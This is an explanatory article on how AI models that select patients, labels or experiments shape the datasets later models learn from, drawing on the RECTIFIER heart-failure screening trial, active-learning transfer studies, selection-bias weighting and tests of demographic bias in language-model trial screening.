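# When AI selects the evidence that later AI systems learn from

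## How one model's choices become another model's training data

Machine learning models learn from records such as patients' charts, trial results, published studies and pages of text. Other models now help determine which records are created and which ones a dataset keeps. A model trained on that dataset has no examples of what the earlier models passed over. If it then helps select records, the gap can carry over into the next dataset.

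Most of such a chain exists in heart failure research. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes how the hospital system randomly assigned 4,476 patients to manual or AI-assisted screening for a trial called COPILOT-HF. In the manual arm, staff read the charts. In the AI arm, a generative AI tool named RECTIFIER checked clinical notes against the trial's criteria, and staff then briefly reviewed the charts it had marked eligible. The AI arm found 458 eligible patients, of whom 35 enrolled, and the manual arm found 284, of whom 19 enrolled. The researchers found no significant differences in race, gender or ethnicity between the two groups of enrolled patients, but with only 54 people enrolled, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant. Because staff in the AI arm reviewed only the charts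 that the tool had marked eligible, they could catch patients it had wrongly included but not those it had wrongly excluded.

COPILOT-HF tests whether a remote team of navigators and pharmacists can get more patients onto recommended drugs. *Rationale and Design of the Cooperative Program for ImpLementation of Optimal Therapy* (Blood, Unlu and colleagues, 2026) lists the data the trial records about these patients, including prescriptions, blood pressure, kidney injury, hospital stays and deaths. A model could learn from such data to predict who does well on which treatment, but Blood and colleagues plan only statistical comparisons between groups of patients and do not mention training a model.

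Other heart failure trials have already served that purpose. In *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, Santana, Katayama and colleagues (2026) trained models on four of them, all in patients whose hearts still pump out a normal or near-normal fraction of their blood. The largest, TOPCAT, compared the drug spironolactone with a placebo and had a roughly neutral result. The method first uses patients' traits at the start of the trial and the drug's average effect to predict how much each patient's symptom score will change. It then looks in the remaining variation for traits associated with a larger or smaller difference between drug and placebo. In TOPCAT, patients with above-median predicted benefit scored 2.4 points better on the drug than on placebo, while the rest scored 4.8 points worse, a separation of 7.2 points. On the questionnaire used, 5 points is the usual threshold for a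 clinically important difference.

Santana and colleagues then repeated the analysis without the Russian and Georgian sites, where earlier work had raised doubts about whether the patients really had the disease. The separation rose to 12.1 points. Some of that rise may come from the smaller sample (719 patients instead of 1,536), and the model explained less of the variation among held-out patients (18.9%, down from 26.6%). Still, changing which patients were included changed what the model learned about who benefits. Santana and colleagues suggest that future trials enrol the patients whom such a model predicts will benefit. A model would then be choosing the patients, and the trial's results could train the next model.

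Models that predict how treatment effects vary between patients are an unreliable basis for choosing patients. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, a scoping review, describes two reports that applied the same machine learning method to data from the same blood pressure trials. One found that patients differed in how much they benefited, and the other did not. In another case, the result changed with the random seed.

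RECTIFIER had no part in the trials that Santana and colleagues used, and nobody has combined the two systems. Doing so would create what *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, calls a hidden feedback loop. In such a loop, two separate systems affect each other through the world, as when two investment firms' models each trade on prices that the other has moved. The paper considers hidden loops harder to deal with than direct ones, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data. This makes sense because the team that builds a treatment model may not know that a screening tool helped choose the patients.

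A few terms make such chains easier to compare. A *selector* is a model whose output decides, alone or with people, which patients, studies, labels or texts enter a dataset. A *later model* is any model trained on data that a selector helped to choose, whether or not it is a new version of the selector. The *target population* is the full set that the dataset should stand for, and *representativeness* is how closely the dataset's make-up matches that set on the features that matter for its use. In a *selection loop*, a selector shapes a dataset, a later model learns from it, and that model selects in turn. The loop is *closed* only if someone has documented every link. (Engineers use "closed loop" more loosely, for any system whose output feeds back into its input.)

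The choice of target population depends on what the data are for. COPILOT-HF takes adults who speak English or Spanish, have seen a Mass General Brigham clinician in the past two years and have had a heart scan in the same period. A dataset could match those patients exactly and still misrepresent people with heart failure who rarely see a doctor, and improving the screening tool would not fix that.

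### What a model can change

A model can alter later data by choosing which cases enter the record, changing their outcomes, or writing the content itself. A model used for trial screening, for example, chooses cases. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives an example of changed outcomes. A hospital model gives a patient a high risk score for readmission, the score prompts extra follow-up, the follow-up works, and the record shows no readmission. This is called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome because people act on it. Text written by a language model can also end up in its successors' training data, and repeated training of this kind can lose rare material, an effect known as model collapse.

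*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) classifies these routes by dividing automated decision-making into a series of blocks. A person comes from the population with certain real characteristics, some of which are measured as features. A model uses the features to make a prediction, which leads to a decision and later an outcome. The features and the outcome may then join the data for the next round of training. A feedback loop exists wherever the decision feeds back into one of these blocks, and the type of loop depends on which block the decision changes.

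| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from Pagan and colleagues | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up for the next decision | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Representation |
| ML model | Which cases join the training or test data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got loans | Representation, evaluation |
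| Individual | A person's real characteristics | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions | Historical |
| Feature | The measured characteristics | A repaid loan raises a credit score | Measurement |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement |

Choosing cases is mostly an example of the ML model loop, because a case enters the dataset only if the decision about it is positive. If the hospital or lender recorded the outcome either way, there would be no loop of this type, however biased the decisions. With selective labels, the decision affects only whether the outcome is known, since outcomes are known only for cases that an earlier decision caused someone to test or follow up. Choosing cases also creates a sampling loop when the people turned away stop coming.

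Changed outcomes fall under the outcome loop, or under the individual loop if a treatment alters the patient's underlying health. The scheme has no separate category for model-written content. Pagan and colleagues checked it against 24 papers, many of them about fairness, and every record in the scheme starts with a person drawn from a population. The ML model loop is the nearest fit because the model's output changes the training set, but that loop describes a model that selects from existing data, while a model that writes adds new data.

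*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that in systems that suggest products or videos, only recommended items get feedback from users. Adding this feedback to the training set amplifies representation bias, and adding it to the test set skews the evaluation too. A later model can therefore score well while doing badly on the cases a selector left out, because the test lacks them as well.

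### The arithmetic of selection

A group's share of a dataset is proportional to its share of the target population times its chance of selection. For two groups A and B, with population shares *p* and chances of selection *s*, B's share of the dataset is

$$d_B = \frac{p_B\, s_B}{p_A\, s_A + p_B\, s_B}$$

Suppose 1,000 patients are eligible, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. The selector's *recall*, the share of eligible patients that it finds, is 90% for A and 70% for B. It finds 720 patients from A and 140 from B, so B makes up 140 of 860, or 16.3% of the dataset instead of 20%. Overall recall is 86%, which looks good but doesn't reveal the gap between the groups. For given group sizes, B's share depends only on the ratio of the two recalls, so halving them to 45% and 35% would halve the dataset but leave B's share at 16.3%.

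B's share in later rounds depends on where the candidates come from. If each round draws afresh from the population, B stays at 16.3% and the error doesn't grow. If each round instead selects from the previous round's dataset, the ratio of B patients to A patients falls to 7/9 of its previous value each time. B's share then drops to 13.1%, then 10.5%, and is about 2% after ten rounds.

The same multiplication applies to the steps within a single round. To enrol in COPILOT-HF, patients had to be found by a search of billing codes and scan reports, pass the screening, have no objection from their own doctor, answer an invitation and consent. In the AI arm of the screening experiment, about 8% of the patients found eligible enrolled. Because so many were lost after the screening, a difference between groups in how often patients answer the phone could easily outweigh a difference in the tool's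 recall.

The calculations so far hold recall fixed, but a retrained selector may get worse at finding B as examples of B become scarce. Suppose that candidates come fresh from the population each time, that each round's dataset trains the next selector, and that recall for B drops by two percentage points for every point by which B's share of the data falls short of 20%. B's share then falls and settles at about 13.8%. If recall drops by five points instead, B's share falls to 16.3%, 12.5%, 8.3% and 3.1% over the first four rounds, and in the fifth the selector finds nobody from B. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that B can disappear from the data even with fresh candidates if recall is sensitive enough to the training data. That sensitivity has to be measured in real selectors.

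Simulations with more realistic learning rules produce the same decline. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) simulates two groups that start at equal size, with a classifier that works about equally well for both. In each round, people leave in proportion to the errors the classifier makes on their group. One group becomes slightly smaller by chance. Minimizing average error then favors the larger group, so the classifier gets worse for the smaller group and more of its members leave. After 500 rounds, almost none remain. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, 2019) shows that a group can disappear from the sample even when the decisions satisfy commonly used fairness criteria.

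A group can stop shrinking before it disappears. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform where users who received no recommendation left, and where newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 and then held steady. All of these results depend on a rule for leaving that the researchers specified themselves, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

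### Compared with what?

Selection can also improve a dataset. A selector can search for people whom the usual process misses, or remove cases that do not belong in the target population, which is how Santana and colleagues interpret the sharper TOPCAT result. Feedback can also correct errors. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation produced new, accurate information about the user, and the error eventually disappeared. In their simulation of an ML model loop, predictions for the less interested group also became accurate, but much later than for the other group, and only because noise occasionally led the model to select one of its members. Adding noise deliberately can have the same effect, which is why Sculley and colleagues recommend some randomization.

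Whether a selector helps or harms depends on what it replaces. Suppose staff reading charts by hand would have found 90% of group A but only 50% of group B, producing a dataset that was 12.2% B. The selector in the worked example raises B's share to 16.3%, which is an improvement but still below B's share of the population.

AI selection should be compared with the human selection it would replace, which has a poor record. *Exploring the ethical issues posed by AI and big data technologies* cites research that found African American and Hispanic patients significantly under-represented in key US cardiovascular trials, most of all in trials of coronary bypass surgery. Trained staff are also not especially reliable at reading charts. According to *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, a review, the AI tool RECTIFIER was 97.9% to 100% accurate across 13 eligibility criteria,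 compared with 91.7% to 100% for study staff. But accuracy on each criterion does not show whether the tool misses patients from one group more often than others, and a model that learned to imitate past recruiters could reproduce their omissions faster.

Clinical researchers have a standard measure for the comparison with the population, the *participation-to-prevalence ratio*. *Twenty years of participation of racialised groups in type 2 diabetes* gives it as

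$$\text{PPR} = \frac{\text{group's percentage of trial participants}}{\text{group's percentage of people with the disease}}$$

If 80% of a trial's participants and 80% of the people with diabetes belong to racialised groups, the ratio of the two shares is 1. *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* treats a ratio below 0.8 as under-representation and one above 1.2 as over-representation. *Participation of Black US Residents in Clinical Trials of 24 Cardiovascular Drugs* uses the same thresholds for drugs approved between 2006 and 2020.

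In the worked example, dividing by B's 20% share of eligible patients gives a ratio of 0.81 after one round, which passes, so nobody would have flagged the first dataset. But if each round selects from the previous round's dataset, the ratio drops to 0.66 after the second round and 0.53 after the third.

*Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs* found that women's enrolment met or exceeded their share of the disease in 67% of pivotal trials, but cautions that prevalence figures depend on who gets a diagnosis. Where doctors built the diagnostic criteria around men's symptoms, the count of women with the disease may be too low, and a trial can look balanced while enrolling too few women. A model that influences diagnosis could lower both women's share of trial participants and their share of diagnosed patients, leaving the ratio between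 the two near 1. The ratio also compares only the sizes of groups. On the simulated platform where uninterested users left, the people who stayed were the most interested members of both groups, so even the group that had grown was no longer typical of its own population.

### Four links

For a selection loop to count as closed, someone has to have documented each of four links:

1. A model selects. Its output affects which cases enter a dataset in actual use, beyond a test on old records.
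2. The dataset changes because of it, compared with what people or an older method would have gathered. Fybish and Susnjak separate shifts that a model causes from those that come from outside. An ageing population alters a hospital's data with no model involved.
3. A later model trains on that dataset.
4. The later model selects in turn, and its choices feed another dataset.

For heart failure, the randomized comparison documents the first link. The second link holds for the number of patients enrolled, but the experiment detected no change in their make-up. That a model would be trained on COPILOT-HF data is an inference from what Santana and colleagues did with other trials, and they have so far only proposed using a treatment model to enrol patients.

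## Labels chosen by a learning algorithm and reused by its successors

Machine learning researchers have often used labelled text to test what happens when one model picks the training data and a different model learns from them, a step still missing in heart failure research. These experiments grew out of *active learning*, in which a model picks which examples people label next.

The reason for active learning is cost. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that marking up speech word by word takes ten times as long as the recording lasts. The usual cycle, which some software for screening studies in systematic reviews also follows, has five steps:

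1. People label a small starting set, often a random one.
2. A model trains on it.
3. The model scores every item in a large unlabelled pool.
4. People label the items with the highest scores, and these join the training set.
5. The model retrains and scores what is left, until the budget runs out.

This is a selection loop by design, because each retrained model picks the next batch.

The most common scoring rule is *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the items whose labels the model can predict with the least confidence. One measure of uncertainty is entropy,

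$$H(x) = -\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\log_2 P(y \mid x)$$

where *P(y | x)* is the probability that the model gives to label *y* for item *x*. With two possible labels, entropy peaks at 1 when the model puts each at 50%. Suppose a model sorts clinical notes by whether they describe heart failure, and there is money to label two of these six:

| Note | Predicted probability of heart failure | Entropy | Picked |
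|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.19 | No |
| 2 | 71% | 0.87 | No |
| 3 | 55% | 0.99 | Yes |
| 4 | 46% | 1.00 | Yes |
| 5 | 8% | 0.40 | No |
| 6 | 2% | 0.14 | No |

Skipping notes 1 and 6 usually saves money, since a label would probably just confirm the prediction. But suppose note 6 describes heart failure in abbreviations that never appeared in the starting set, and the model confidently predicts otherwise. The note then stays at the bottom of the list unless other labels happen to change the prediction. A whole group of items can go unlabeled this way. Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, call this the missed cluster problem. If the starting labels all come from two groups in the middle of the data, a rule that samples near the boundary between them may never select items from the groups further out.

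Choosing which examples to label by uncertainty can reduce the number of labels a model needs. In an example from Settles, a model learning to tell baseball posts from hockey posts reached 81% accuracy with 30 labels when it picked the posts by uncertainty, and 73% when they were picked at random.

### When a different model learns from the labels

Settles warned in a survey that a training set chosen by active learning is "inherently tied to the model that was used to generate it". The set may be less useful if researchers later switch to another type of model, as they tend to when the field advances. The evidence at the time was mixed. Labels chosen by a simple probabilistic classifier also worked well for decision trees, but labels chosen by one language parser worked badly for other parsers. Settles advised considering random sampling, at least for pilot studies, when the eventual model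 is unknown.

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested the warning in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*. They took four fully labelled English datasets: film reviews, subjective and objective statements, types of question, and product reviews. They hid the labels and revealed only those for the examples a selector model picked. Three models took turns as selector: a support vector machine using word counts, a convolutional neural network (CNN), and an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sentence as a sequence of words. They then trained every model on each selector's set and compared the results with training on a random set of the same size. They tried three selection rules and measured accuracy, averaged over ten runs, when the sets reached 10% and 20% of the pool.

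When the same model picked the examples and learned from them, the picked set beat the random one in 60.9% of comparisons. When a different model learned from them, the picked set did better in 48 of 128 comparisons (37.5%), worse in 75 and the same in 5. Many of the differences are only a few tenths of a percentage point, so the number of wins matters less than the size of the extremes. The best transferred set gained 1.9 points over random. The worst, a set of product reviews picked by an LSTM and used to train a CNN, lost 8.9 points.

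The film review results, with uncertainty sampling and 20% of the pool labelled, show how much depends on the learner (figures are accuracy in percent):

| Model that learns | Random set | Picked by support vector machine | Picked by CNN | Picked by LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 68.2 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| CNN | 69.4 | 69.1 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| LSTM | 67.2 | 65.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 |

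The support vector machine gained from everyone's picks. The LSTM lost with everyone's, though least with its own.

The task matters too. When Lowell and colleagues also tested two models on tagging names of people, places and organizations in text, every transferred set matched or beat the random one. They could not predict which tasks would go well, and pointed out that a practitioner couldn't either without paying for a large random sample, the expense that active learning is meant to avoid.

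Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, repeated the exercise with three language models of the next generation, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They tested 72 transfers, combining four datasets, three rules for picking texts and six pairings of selector and learner. Each transfer ran in batches of 50 texts until people would have labelled 1,500. They compared the learner's performance over the whole run with its performance when trained on randomly selected texts. Forty transfers were significantly better than random selection, 15 showed no clear difference and 17 were worse. When the first 500 labels were left out, 56 were better, 11 showed no clear difference and 5 were worse. All 18 transfers succeeded at telling subjective from objective statements, but 8 of 18 failed at classifying question types.

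These results are better than those from 2018, though the two studies measure success differently, and the three newer models are much more alike than a support vector machine and an LSTM. Changing models still hurt performance. When the same model picked the examples and learned from them, only 2 of 36 runs did worse than random selection.

They argue that a set transfers well when the selector picks items similar to those the learner would have picked for itself, and in a similar order. To measure this, they compared the two models' batches at each step, paired the most similar texts, and averaged the distances between them. A larger average distance was associated with worse transfer on all four datasets, but the correlations were weak (−0.11 to −0.38), so most of the variation has some other cause.

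The picking rule affected the mismatch more than the choice of models did. BADGE, which picks items that are both uncertain and different from each other, had the smallest mismatch and succeeded in 20 of 24 transfers. Plain entropy succeeded in 10 and failed in 11. Jelenić and colleagues suspect that entropy concentrates on one small cluster of difficult texts at a time, and that different models work through the clusters in different orders. The sets they pick grow more alike as they cover more of the clusters, which would explain why entropy caught up after the first 500 labels.

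Both studies are simulations on datasets that somebody had already cleaned and labelled. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, argue that such simulations could understate or overstate the benefit of choosing which examples to label. They could understate it because a cleaned pool is so uniform that a random sample does nearly as well as a carefully chosen one. They could overstate it because researchers tend to begin with a balanced starting set, which real projects can't count on. Margatina and Aletras lean towards the view that simulations understate the benefit. They also note that a project can retrain a badly trained model but can't recover a labelling budget it has already spent.

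### Tests in 2026

Recent work often uses a small model to choose which examples to label for a large one. Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026) found in *σTransfer* that this can fail even when the two models differ only in size. The measure of uncertainty used to choose examples depends on a setting whose effect changes with the width of the network. Under standard practice, a small network's ranking of which images of handwritten digits to label had a correlation of 0.07 with that of a network 32 times as wide. After Bergna and colleagues rescaled the setting and the networks' training to allow for width, the correlation was 0.75, and the large network learned almost as well from the small one's choices as from its own.

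A small GPT-style language model then picked news articles to be labeled for one 16 times as wide. The large model's accuracy was 0.14 percentage points lower than with its own picks. The small gap is weak evidence that picks transfer well, because both versions started from 5,000 labels and added only 250, so more than 95% of the training set didn't depend on which model picked. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, having trained on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

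*Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) reports a similar test in chemistry, using models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on each one. Training started with 50 labelled structures, and each of 20 rounds added 150 more. Choosing structures using a pretrained model's internal representations gave lower errors in predicted forces than choosing at random on all three datasets. Choosing them by disagreement among a committee of models gave mixed results.

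In both 2026 studies, the selector and the learner belong to the same model family. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the situation that worried Settles, in which a dataset is still used after the whole type of model that selected it has been replaced.

### Correcting for the chance of selection

If a selector picks items at random with known chances, an analyst can correct for the uneven selection by weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of being selected. Suppose a pool holds 800 clinical notes of a common kind and 200 of a rare kind. The selector sends each common note for labelling with a chance of 10% and each rare one with a chance of 2%, so on average people label 80 common notes and 4 rare ones. A model misreads 5% of common notes and 40% of rare ones, which is 12% of the pool, but the expected error rate among the 84 labelled notes is only 6.7%. Weighting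 corrects this by counting each labelled common note ten times and each labelled rare note fifty times. The 4 expected errors on common notes then count as 40 and the 1.6 on rare notes count as 80, which makes 120 errors in 1,000 notes, or 12%.

If the rare notes have no chance of selection, there is nothing to weight. The estimate drops to 4%, and the analyst has no sign that anything is wrong. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, give the general result for their own weighted estimates:

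$$E[\tilde R] = r - E\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n \in I} L_n\right]$$

Here *r* is the model's true average error, *N* is the size of the pool, *I* is the set of items with no chance of selection and *L* is the error on each of them. In the example, the expression is 12% minus 80/1,000. Nobody can calculate the missing term from the labelled data, because it depends on labels that nobody collected.

The usual form of uncertainty sampling creates this problem because it selects only the items with the highest uncertainty scores, so all other items in that round have zero chance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either converting the scores into probabilities and sampling from those, or picking an item completely at random a small fraction of the time. Either method has to be in place before labelling starts. Afterwards, the only remedy is to label some of the items the selector rejected, as in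 an audit sample.

The weights also need a small adjustment in practice, because active learning draws items from a fixed pool one after another and never draws the same one twice. For the *m*-th of *M* labels, Farquhar and colleagues use

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

where *q* is the chance that this draw would land on this item. If every remaining item is equally likely, all the weights equal 1. An item that was half as likely as that gets a weight of nearly 2 when the pool is much larger than the labelled set.

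Weighting is more reliable for measuring a model than for training one. When Farquhar and colleagues trained with these weights, linear regression improved, but neural networks on image data did about the same or slightly worse. They attribute this to two errors that partly cancel. A flexible model fits its training data too closely, which makes it look better than it is, while an actively chosen set contains many hard cases, which make the model look worse. The weights correct only the second error, so it no longer offsets the first.

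The weights even allow one model to choose the questions used to measure another's performance. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 400 labels. When Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model from a different family, chose the questions, the error in the estimated performance was less than half the error with random questions. The advantage nearly vanished when the large model had worked examples in its prompt, and when a small Llama 2 model chose the questions, the estimate was slightly worse than with random ones.

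Van Tulder and Loog point to two limits that remain even when every item has some chance of being picked. The first is that rare picks get very large weights. In the example above, one misread rare note moves the estimated error rate by five percentage points. They constructed a dataset with scattered outliers on which a learner did consistently worse with weighted picks than with a random sample, although they had to tune the dataset carefully to get that result. The second limit, which seems more serious for these methods, is that a model that needs to know the variation among rare notes can't learn it from four notes, even if they are weighted to count as 200. Van Tulder and Loog conclude that no actively chosen set can suit every later learner, because any active strategy must sample some regions thinly.

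### Experiments chosen by algorithms and by chemists

In a laboratory, the label is the result of an experiment, so a skipped item has no label until someone runs the experiment. Settles describes an early case, the "robot scientist" that King and colleagues built to study yeast metabolism. An algorithm chose a yeast mutant and a mixture of nutrients, a robot tested whether the mutant grew, and the result informed the next choice. Materials cost a third as much as when the robot always ran the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as with random experiments. The experiments were real, but this comparison of costs doesn't show how useful the resulting data would be to a different model.

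Chemists who choose reactants by hand also leave gaps in the data. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, examined 5,010 published crystal structures of metal oxides made using amines, a class of organic molecule. Of the 415 amines, 70 (17%) appeared in 79% of the structures. The pattern is consistent with chemists reusing amines that others have already published, which would be a selection loop without AI.

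To test whether popular amines work better, Jia and colleagues ran 548 experiments with randomly generated conditions on 55 amines that are easy to buy. Popularity did not predict success. At least one good crystal formed for 17 of the 27 popular amines and for 21 of the 28 unpopular or unused ones.

They then trained models to predict which reactions would produce crystals. One training set held 467 reactions that people had chosen, including failures, and the other held 370 random reactions using the same 37 amines. They tested the models on 110 new reactions with amines that were in neither set. The best model trained on the human-chosen data was right 69% of the time, and the best trained on the random data was right 79% of the time. Always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time, since 69 of the 110 reactions failed, so the model trained on human-chosen data had learned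 very little about these amines. It identified 46% of the successful reactions, compared with 85% for the model trained on random data.

The test conditions were also random, which favors the model trained on random conditions. That is fair if the aim is to explore unfamiliar chemistry, but less fair if the aim is to predict the reactions that chemists normally attempt. A follow-up tested reactions that one model predicted would succeed and the other did not. For the two amines where each model had such predictions, the model trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 against 12 in 20. For six other amines, only the model trained on random data had such predictions, and at least one reaction worked for each amine.

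## Patients picked for trials and research cohorts

Like chemists' habits, clinical trials leave gaps in the data, because nobody learns how a drug works in patients who never enrol. Language models now help choose patients by checking health records against a trial's eligibility criteria. Older software could search only coded fields such as diagnoses and lab results. But *AI Tool Adding Speed and Diversity to Cleveland Clinic Trials* (Borfitz, 2026) reports a cardiologist's estimate that roughly 80% of the data in electronic records is in notes and imaging reports.

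### How a model screens a record

Screening starts with an ordinary database query, because running a language model over every record in a hospital system would take too long and cost too much. For the heart failure trial COPILOT-HF, the query selected patients with a recent visit and heart scan and removed those who already took the recommended drugs or could not tolerate them, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials*, a set of slides by Blood, a developer of the screening tool RECTIFIER.

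The next step, retrieval, finds the parts of the notes relevant to each criterion. Software converts every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. The language model reads only these passages and answers yes or no. Blood estimates that screening would cost about 150 times as much without retrieval. However, *Reasoning-Guided Retrieval Improves Oncology Trial Eligibility Matching From Clinical Notes* (Shetye, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with retrieval often miss evidence dispersed across a record.

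The answers then combine into a decision. Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Discovery*, a survey of these systems, define a rule that amounts to

$$\text{eligible}(P) \iff M(c,P)=1 \text{ for all } c \in C_{inc} \ \text{ and } \ M(c,P)=0 \text{ for all } c \in C_{exc}$$

Here *M(c, P)* is 1 if the model classifies patient *P* as meeting criterion *c*, *C<sub>inc</sub>* is the set of conditions for entry, and *C<sub>exc</sub>* is the set of reasons for exclusion.

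One wrong answer on any criterion is enough to exclude an eligible patient, so small error rates add up. In its first test, RECTIFIER was nearly always right on each criterion, but Ghosh and colleagues report its overall accuracy as 92.7%, compared with 89.1% for study staff. Suppose a model judges each of 13 criteria correctly 98% of the time for eligible patients with full records and 96% of the time for those with sparse ones. If the errors are independent, it finds 77% of the first group and 59% of the second, a difference of 18 points in recall.

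A fact missing from the notes can exclude a patient or keep them eligible, depending on the criterion. If a trial requires symptoms of heart failure and the notes don't mention any, a model will probably answer that the patient has none and exclude them. If the trial excludes people on dialysis and the notes don't mention it, the model will probably answer that the patient isn't on dialysis and keep them in. RECTIFIER read the notes for one inclusion criterion and twelve exclusion criteria, so sparse notes were a disadvantage on only one of the thirteen. The earlier query for a recent scan and visit was more likely to exclude people with sparse records. A cancer trial that requires a particular tumor marker, stage and treatment history has many more criteria on which a missing fact can exclude a patient.

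Some systems treat missing facts as a separate answer. Cleveland Clinic used one such system, Synapsis AI, to find patients for a trial in transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, a disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Reliably Unlock EHR Data to Determine Clinical Trial Eligibility* explains that the system checked 32 criteria and could mark each one as accepted, rejected, borderline or missing. Patients with one or two missing or borderline criteria still went to a human reviewer. Of the 46 patients whom the system matched, only 4 met every criterion. A rule that required patients to meet every criterion would have excluded the other 42, and reviewers judged 39 of those to be good matches.

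Patients can drop out at every step, including after the model has finished:

| Step | Who can drop out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Database query | People without the right code, scan or recent visit | Synapsis AI read only records with amyloid-related diagnosis codes |
| Retrieval | People whose evidence is spread over many notes or clinics | A biopsy result in a scanned letter from another hospital |
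| Judging criteria | People whose notes leave out a required fact | Symptoms that a doctor noticed but did not write down |
| Human review | People who seem unsuitable for reasons outside the protocol | Cleveland Clinic's reviewers could turn down patients with advanced dementia |
| Contact and consent | People who don't answer or don't want to join, or whose doctor is too busy | 423 of the 458 patients found with RECTIFIER did not enrol |

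In *Why AI-Based Clinical Trial Matching Has Yet to Solve the Problem*, a 2026 article from ASCO AI in Oncology, the oncologist Charles Jiang argues that developers give little attention to what happens after a match. The doctor still has to work out which biopsies the trial needs, how long the patient must be off other drugs and whom to call. Community doctors do this work unpaid. A perfect match is therefore less likely to lead to enrolment at a small local practice than at a research hospital, whatever the model's recall.

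### What the RECTIFIER trial could detect

The randomized comparison of RECTIFIER with manual screening appeared as a research letter in *JAMA* on February 17, 2025, according to HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025). The AI arm found more eligible patients (458 against 284) and enrolled more (35 against 19). Staff spent the same number of hours per week on each arm. The people who phoned patients did not know which arm a patient came from, as Mass General Brigham explains, so the calls should not have favored either arm.

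The researchers did look at demographics. About 88% of the patients were white, 5.6% were Black and 5.0% were Hispanic. Blood gives the share found eligible in each group:

| Group | Manual screening | AI-assisted screening | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 21.6% | 22.4% | 0.63 |
| Black | 14.3% | 17.1% | 0.61 |
| Hispanic | 9.4% | 18.3% | 0.14 |
| Women | 21.7% | 20.7% | 0.62 |
| Most deprived fifth of areas | 24.2% | 23.7% | 0.92 |

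These must be shares of the charts each arm screened, because 284 is only 12.7% of all the patients assigned to manual screening. That implies staff screened roughly 1,300 charts by hand and more than 2,000 with the tool. RECTIFIER's advantage was therefore mostly speed. It found about the same proportion of eligible patients per chart as people did, which fits with it having little effect on the make-up of the group.

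The largest difference in the table is for Hispanic patients, and it favors the tool. But 9.4% of the Hispanic patients whose charts staff had time to read is only about half a dozen people. Black patients had lower rates than white patients in both arms. They may have been eligible less often, or both methods may have missed eligible Black patients more often. The trial data are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because nobody rechecked the patients RECTIFIER rejected.

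Enrolment determines the trial's data, and far fewer patients were enrolled. If 5.6% of them were Black, the AI arm would have about two Black participants and the manual arm about one. If the manual arm had enrolled no Black patients, the AI arm would have needed 7 out of 35, or 20%, for the difference to be statistically significant by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. If the AI arm had enrolled none, the manual arm would have needed at least 3 out of 19. The lack of a significant difference between the enrolled groups is therefore compatible with the tool having doubled a minority's share or removed it entirely.

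Blood and two colleagues on the study hold equity in the company AIwithCare, and Blood lists a pending patent on retrieval for medical data. The randomized design limits how much these interests could affect the counts of eligible patients, but the interests matter more for what the developers choose to measure next.

### The same patient with a different label

Inventing patients allows a much larger sample. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* describes a test of nine language models on 58 real protocols for US trials. For each protocol, the researchers wrote 15 short patient descriptions, which physicians checked. They made 34 versions of each description with the same clinical details, one with no identity label and 33 with labels for gender, race, income, housing, employment or sexual orientation. This produced 5,324,400 evaluations, 20 for each combination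 of model and version.

The models rated eligibility on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers had decided that differences under 0.10 were trivial. Most labels moved the score by less than 0.05. The one exception was homelessness, which lowered it by 0.12. The models also rated how well each patient would follow the trial's requirements and whether the patient had the resources to take part. The homelessness label lowered those ratings by 0.60 and 0.72 points, about five and six times its effect on eligibility.

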